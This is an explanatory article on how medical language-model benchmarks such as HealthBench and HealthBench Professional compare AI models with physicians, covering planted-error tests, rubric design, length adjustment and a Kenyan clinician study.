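To plant the errors, the researchers drew up a list of 13 error types from the medical literature and had clinicians check it. Two AI models then separately decided which types could apply to each answer, since a wrong dose, for example, can only be added to an answer that mentions a drug. The model that inserted the errors did not have the rubrics. Software checked the edits, and an AI judge confirmed that the error was present and could plausibly affect care. This produced 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers from 458 conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded with the usual HealthBench rubrics.

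The two versions tied in 57.7% of pairs. The original scored higher in 31.1%, and the altered copy in 11.2%. Farrow and colleagues summarised these results with the paired AUROC, a measure of how often a score ranks the better answer of a pair above the worse one:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A value of 1 means that the original always wins, and 0.5 is what chance would produce. HealthBench's value is 0.599 (95% confidence interval 0.571 to 0.628), which is the 59.9% given in the first section. Some of the original's wins may be due to chance. If random variation in grading favours each version equally often, the original won by chance in as many pairs as it lost, which was 11.2%. That leaves about 20% of pairs in which the rubric detected the error.

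The clinical reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist, and two of them looked at each pair. They judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error could change diagnosis or treatment. One altered answer about a child's ear infection recommended aspirin instead of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Both reviewers objected because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness, in children.

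The table shows the rubric results for eight of the error types alongside the reviewers' judgements. Each percentage in the last column comes from only 18 reviews, so small differences there mean little.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Tie | Paired AUROC | Reviews judging that it could change care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising someone to wait who needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 0.846 | 100% |
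| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 0.774 | 94% |
| Drug that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 0.761 | 94% |
| Missing a critical step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 0.615 | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 0.593 | 78% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 0.541 | 100% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 0.518 | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 0.516 | 50% |

The rubrics did reasonably well on failures that their writers could foresee, such as telling someone with an emergency to wait, but nobody can list every wrong dose in advance. The result for missing steps is more surprising because the test gives so much weight to completeness. More than half of the planted omissions left the score unchanged, so a rubric can cover a lot of content and still have no criterion for the step that matters.

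Ties remained the most common result when Farrow and colleagues used two other graders, so GPT-4.1 was probably not the main cause. In 380 tied pairs, an automated fact-checker that searched the web detected most of the planted errors. It selected the error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those flags may have been false alarms and others real mistakes by o3.

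Given these findings, the physicians who worked from the newer models' answers may have made some of them safer, even though the two sets of answers scored almost the same (0.48 and 0.49). A physician who corrected a wrong dose would probably have gained no points for it, and one who removed unnecessary detail could have lost some.

They are equally consistent with physicians having introduced errors that the rubrics missed. Farrow and colleagues planted errors only in answers from AI models, and did not count the errors that models or physicians make on their own. Their study shows that HealthBench is a weak tool for comparing the errors of models and physicians, but it provides no evidence about which makes more.

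### Expert opinion as the standard

A further problem is that physicians wrote the rubrics from their own judgement. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of high-quality clinical evidence. Evidence-based medicine ranks sources by how well they guard against bias. The ranking in *Med-R²* (2025) puts systematic reviews first, followed by randomised trials and cohort studies, and expert opinion last.

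Mutisya and colleagues warn that rubrics based on opinion can turn regional habits and the quirks of individual clinicians into a standard. They consider the risk greatest in low- and middle-income countries, because local guidelines there may differ from the rubrics and HealthBench has little coverage of neglected tropical diseases. They propose linking criteria to specific versions of clinical guidelines and giving more weight to criteria with stronger evidence, using GRADE, a common system for rating the certainty of medical evidence.

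The objection applies to the physicians' scores as well as the models'. An unaided physician who follows sound local practice can lose points because the physician who wrote the rubric works where practice differs. In OpenAI's own check of the consensus criteria, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, so some of the points unaided physicians lost may reflect differences of opinion. These differences are unlikely to explain most of the 36-point gap, because the models were graded on the same kind of rubric.

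There is also a good case for using physicians' judgement, because guidelines rarely settle how to explain a risk to a frightened parent, which missing detail to ask about first, or what to advise when the recommended drug is unavailable. HealthBench tests many such decisions. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare that grading answers against physician-written criteria was "a very good way to do such evaluations". *MedRealMM* says that several different replies to the same patient may be clinically appropriate, which makes a single reference answer a poor standard. Mutisya and colleagues also allow for exceptions by proposing "contextual override logic" alongside the guidelines.

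*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows that both approaches can be combined. Physicians wrote its 1,536 items, and each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a source passage. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on knowledge of guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on scenarios based on real laboratory cases. In those scenarios, they averaged 0.770 on identifying the relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 on matching it to evidence and 0.160 on making recommendations.

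Automated grading on that test agreed closely with physicians, with a macro F1 of 0.930 against 0.709 for HealthBench's grader. Part of the difference may arise because the newer study compared its grader with the majority vote of three physicians, which is steadier than individual verdicts. Agreement was lower on criteria about applying evidence, where judgement matters most. Links to sources let readers check where a criterion came from, but the links alone wouldn't help graders catch a wrong dose that none of the criteria mention.

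## Later comparisons between models and physicians

In the 2025 experiment, unaided physicians scored 0.13 and the newest models 0.49. Lack of time, questions outside a physician's specialty and rubrics that reward long answers could have widened that gap. Three comparisons from 2026 changed some of these conditions. In April, OpenAI matched physicians to tasks in their specialty and gave them unlimited time. In June, it used a panel of physicians instead of a rubric to judge the answers. In July, researchers based mainly in Kenya and the UK published a comparison with different questions and judges.

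### Specialists with unlimited time

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026, tests models on work that clinicians bring to a chatbot. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, 190 physicians from 50 countries contributed. A physician created each conversation, wrote its rubric and gave a rating from 1 to 7, and other physicians then reviewed the result. OpenAI chose 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. They include 256 consultations about diagnosis or treatment, 142 documentation tasks such as writing notes and patient messages, and 78 research questions.

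For the physician baseline, OpenAI gave each task to a physician with relevant specialist knowledge, who had no time limit and could use the internet and medical databases, but not AI. The table compares the physicians' scores out of 100 with those of GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, both on its own and in ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free workspace for medical professionals. The overall scores come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* and the others from OpenMFM.

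| Tasks | Unaided physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |
| Consultation | 42.7 | about 51.0 | 51.0 |
| Documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |

The physicians came much closer to the models than in 2025. They scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and well above xAI's Grok 4.20 (36.1). Better conditions may have helped them, but OpenAI changed the tasks, the rubrics and the scoring at the same time, so the scores can't show how much.

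GPT-5.4 alone leads by 4.4 points, which may not be statistically significant. OpenMFM gives a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the 15.3-point lead of ChatGPT for Clinicians, which implies a standard error of about 2.4 points. If the standard error for GPT-5.4 is similar, its lead is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual threshold for significance.

The workspace's lead is too large to be chance, but more than half of it comes from documentation tasks. Those tasks make up 27% of the test, so a 32-point difference on them adds about 8.7 points to the overall gap. They also explain most of the workspace's advantage over plain GPT-5.4, which scored nearly as low as the physicians on documentation and just as high as the workspace on consultations. Both use the same underlying model, so something in the workspace's set-up must have brought its documents closer to the rubric criteria.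 Physicians write notes and letters every day, and their score of 32.1 may partly reflect not knowing which details or format would earn points.

### The length adjustment

HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for answer length, which OpenAI's 2025 scoring did not do. OpenAI uses the same formula as for its 2026 scores on the original test, with the same 2,000-character baseline, but the rate is 1.47 points per 500 characters instead of 2.99. A 4,000-character answer therefore loses about 5.9 points, and a 1,000-character answer gains about 2.9. No answer can gain more than about 5.9 points.

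For models, the adjustment works roughly as OpenAI intended. OpenMFM reports that raising GPT-5.4's verbosity setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 points, and the adjustment deducts 3.8 points for 1,300 characters. More reasoning before the answer raised scores by 5.6 to 7.3 points, and that gain remains after the adjustment.

It's less certain that the adjustment is fair to physicians. If their answers averaged 1,000 characters and a model's averaged 3,000, the adjustment would move the two scores 5.9 points closer together. But a physician who writes three sentences may lose far more than that by leaving out content the rubric requires. Neither OpenMFM nor The Decoder gives the length of the physicians' answers, so it is unknown how much brevity still affects their scores after the adjustment.

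### Tasks that OpenAI's models found hard

OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult. About a third of the tasks come from physicians who were trying to make the models fail, and difficult conversations appear about 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. OpenMFM notes that OpenAI based the difficulty ratings on its own models.

This kind of selection works against the models that supplied the ratings. Suppose two models each fail on a fifth of all tasks, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first model would fail every task, while the second would still fail a fifth. If both models failed on the same tasks, the selection would lower their scores equally. OpenAI's selection was much milder, and later models don't repeat every mistake of earlier ones. But the selection should still lower the scores of OpenAI's models relative to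 those of physicians and rival models with different weaknesses.

The results for routine work fit this explanation. On typical tasks from physicians' ordinary use of the chatbot, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 and physicians scored 55.7. On difficult tasks from the same kind of use, the difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). The physicians' average was also lower on the whole test, at 43.7, than on typical routine tasks, so many tasks that were hard for models were probably hard for people too.

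Other parts of the design could favour OpenAI's models. OpenAI set up the rubrics, and GPT-5.4 graded the answers, including its own. Plain GPT-5.4 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 47.0, by only 1.1 points. Selection may have hidden a larger lead, or grading that favoured GPT-5.4 may have produced this small one.

Because of this selection, a score of 59.0 is also a poor measure of how often the product fails in practice. Before the launch, physicians tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work. OpenAI reported that they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, but it gave no physician baseline for comparison.

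### Criteria that combine several requirements

HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria, or about two per task, compared with a median of 11 per task in the original HealthBench, so the verdict on one criterion can decide much of a task's score. About a third of the criteria require "at least one of the following" or "all of the following".

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested how much these lists matter. They split each one into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same answers again. For example, an 8-point criterion that lists four items becomes four 2-point criteria. If the original asked for at least one item, the score of an answer that mentions only one drops from 8 points to 2. If it asked for all four, the score of an answer that mentions three rises from 0 to 6.

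As expected, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores in the tasks that contained them, by 8 to 16 points depending on the model and grader. Splitting the "all" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the tasks that contained them. Over the whole test, these effects were smaller and partly cancelled each other out. Dixit and Hosseini compared six models on 512 tasks, using two graders from outside OpenAI. With every list split, scores fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under one grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 points under the other. Splitting did not change the ranking of the six models under either grader.

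So the wording of the criteria changes absolute scores by a few points, but it doesn't explain why one of these models beat another. None of the answers in that comparison came from GPT-5.4 or from physicians. The wording may affect physicians' scores differently, because a short answer can easily satisfy an "at least one" criterion but miss part of an "all" criterion. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the original scoring may be what the physicians intended. If a patient needs only one correct drug, naming three alternatives would deserve no extra credit.

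They also had five AI models look for other faults in the rubrics. For 89.1% of the tasks, a majority of the models judged that the rubric lacked a criterion for something the prompt required. If so, responses could contain errors that don't affect their scores, as in the planted-error study of the original HealthBench. But the models often disagreed about which rubrics were faulty, and no clinicians checked their judgements.

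### Newer models on HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's models have improved considerably on this test since April, according to scores in the corrected version of the company's September system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Average length, characters | Unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,389 | 59.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,618 | 62.4 | 57.7 |
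| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 11.0 points higher than GPT-5.5 before the adjustment while writing shorter answers, so verbosity can't explain the improvement. Even without a clinical workspace, it scored higher than ChatGPT for Clinicians did in April. In its account of the GPT-6 Astra launch, the AI software company Vellum lists 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, the figure before OpenAI's correction, compared with 60.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1.

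GPT-6 Astra scored 21 points above the physicians' 43.7, a much larger lead than GPT-5.4 had. The comparison is approximate because the physicians' score dates from April and the September card has no new physician baseline. Part of the rise may also come from how OpenAI selected the tasks. A model that answers badly once will often do better on a second attempt, so scores on tasks chosen because models answered them badly tend to rise even if the models haven't improved. These are no longer OpenAI's newest models, since the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

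### A physician panel instead of a rubric

For its June 2026 comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations, again with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these answers with those of several models, considering accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and how well an answer helped with health decisions. OpenAI did not use rubrics or an AI grader to decide which answers were better.

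This design avoids a major weakness of the earlier tests. A physician who notices a wrong dose can mark the answer down even if no criterion covers that dose. The panel can also disregard an omission that makes no difference to the patient.

The panel rated the free model GPT-5.5 Instant above both the physicians and the older models on all the criteria. It also found that the model's answers less often failed to adapt advice to local healthcare, recognise warning signs or the need for a referral, or ask for missing information. Context seeking and emergency referrals are also themes of HealthBench, so the panel's judgement supports the rubric results in both areas.

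It's hard to tell how strong that support is. OpenAI's written account gives the total number of reviewed responses (3,500), but not the size of any difference in ratings, confidence intervals, or a breakdown of the responses by physician and model. With samples of this size, even a small advantage can be statistically significant. If the responses came equally from five sources and the ratings had a standard deviation of one point, a difference of about 0.1 points between two sources would be significant.

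The account also leaves out several details of the method:

- how many physicians wrote answers, and in which specialties
- how many physicians rated each answer, and how often they agreed
- whether the raters knew which answers came from a model
- how long the answers were
- how OpenAI chose the "representative" conversations

Blinding and answer length matter most in this comparison. Raters who know that an answer comes from a colleague may rate it more generously or more harshly. Even blinded raters may prefer a longer, more polished answer, and a panel has no formula to correct for that. The June result shows that the models' advantage doesn't depend entirely on rubrics, but OpenAI's account gives too little detail to determine how large the advantage is.

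### Clinicians and models in Kenya

The Kenyan study is much better documented, and none of its authors list OpenAI as an employer. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared Kenyan clinicians with five models. Two were GPT-4.1 and o3, which OpenAI had used for the newer answers in its 2025 experiment. The others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and MedGemma, and DeepSeek-R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

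The questions came from 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties, who wrote short descriptions of cases like those they saw at work. The researchers sampled 507 of these questions from 12 areas of care, including child health, emergencies and mental health. Fifty-one clinicians wrote the human answers by hand in a workshop, usually taking 10 to 15 minutes for each. Mwaniki and colleagues call these clinicians nurses and clinical officers in the paper's introduction, but state in the methods section that all 51 were medical graduates. More than half had less than a year of professional experience, which the researchers describe as typical of the doctors who supervise nurses in Kenyan primary care.

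Six Kenyan family physicians with 10 to 16 years of experience, working in pairs, rated the answers without being told who had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 in 11 domains, with 5 always the best, so a high score for omissions means little was missing. When two raters differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower score, and larger differences were discussed.

| Domain | Clinicians' average | Range of the five models' averages |
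|---|---|---|
| Few omissions of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Agreement with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Logical structure | 2.96 | 4.30–4.73 |
| Understanding the question | 2.99 | 4.32–4.74 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Clarity | 3.95 | 4.65–4.80 |
| Little unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
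| Fit with local culture and resources | 4.33 | up to 4.86 |
| Avoiding demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

The models did better than the clinicians in nine domains and about as well in the other two. The researchers also estimated the probability that an answer would be rated at least 4. For omissions, the clinicians' probability was 11%, while the models' exceeded 90% in most domains. o3 had the highest average rating in most domains, but the differences between models were small and mostly within the margin of error.

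The largest gap was in omissions, and answer length is an obvious possible explanation. The clinicians' median answer had 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among the models, answers nearly three times as long received similar ratings, so length alone doesn't guarantee a better rating. But no model wrote answers as short as the clinicians', so the study can't show how the models would have done with 100 words.

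The two groups also had different instructions. The clinicians wrote as if advising a nurse and could assume the nurse knew the basics. They had a framework that called for a case summary, investigations and treatment, but they did not see the rating domains. The models were prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, to use local guidelines where appropriate and to give advice suited to a community nurse. Mwaniki and colleagues say that the two tasks "were not intended to be directly equivalent", and that some low ratings may reflect sensible advice for a clinic with few resources.

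Some of the study's choices favoured the clinicians. Before drawing the sample, the researchers removed 231 clinician answers that were incomplete or low-quality. They later excluded 15 more that did not fit the nurses' questions. These exclusions probably raised the clinicians' average, and the paper reports no similar filtering of the models' answers.

The ratings are imprecise. Agreement between raters, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for clinicians' answers and from -0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Random disagreement of this kind is unlikely to produce gaps of more than a point across hundreds of answers, but a shared preference for long, well-organised text could. Mwaniki and colleagues acknowledge that the raters may have recognised the models' answers by their length and structure.

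In the study, an answer from GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.008 and one from o3 about $0.017, compared with $3.35 for a clinician's. These figures cover only the models' usage fees and the clinicians' paid time, not the cost of running a system in a clinic or checking its advice.

All the questions were in English, and each answer was a single reply to a written case, with no physical examination or follow-up questions. The sample was too small to compare results between areas of care. Mwaniki and colleagues cite a similar study from Rwanda in which models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale. The models' ratings fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points when the questions were in Kinyarwanda but remained higher than the clinicians' overall.

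The Kenyan results make it hard to attribute the models' lead entirely to OpenAI's rubrics or grader, because local physicians judged answers to local questions and models from two companies besides OpenAI also beat the clinicians. However, the clinicians were a weaker comparison group than the physicians in HealthBench Professional, since they were mostly junior doctors with about 15 minutes per case rather than specialists with unlimited time.

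### Physicians who can use AI

None of the three comparisons included physicians assisted by AI, so they did not retest OpenAI's 2025 finding that physicians improved the answers of older models but not those of GPT-4.1 and o3.

Mwaniki and colleagues cite randomised studies in routine care in which AI support improved clinicians' decisions. Those studies don't show whether clinicians can improve on a model's advice, because a clinician can benefit from advice without making it better.
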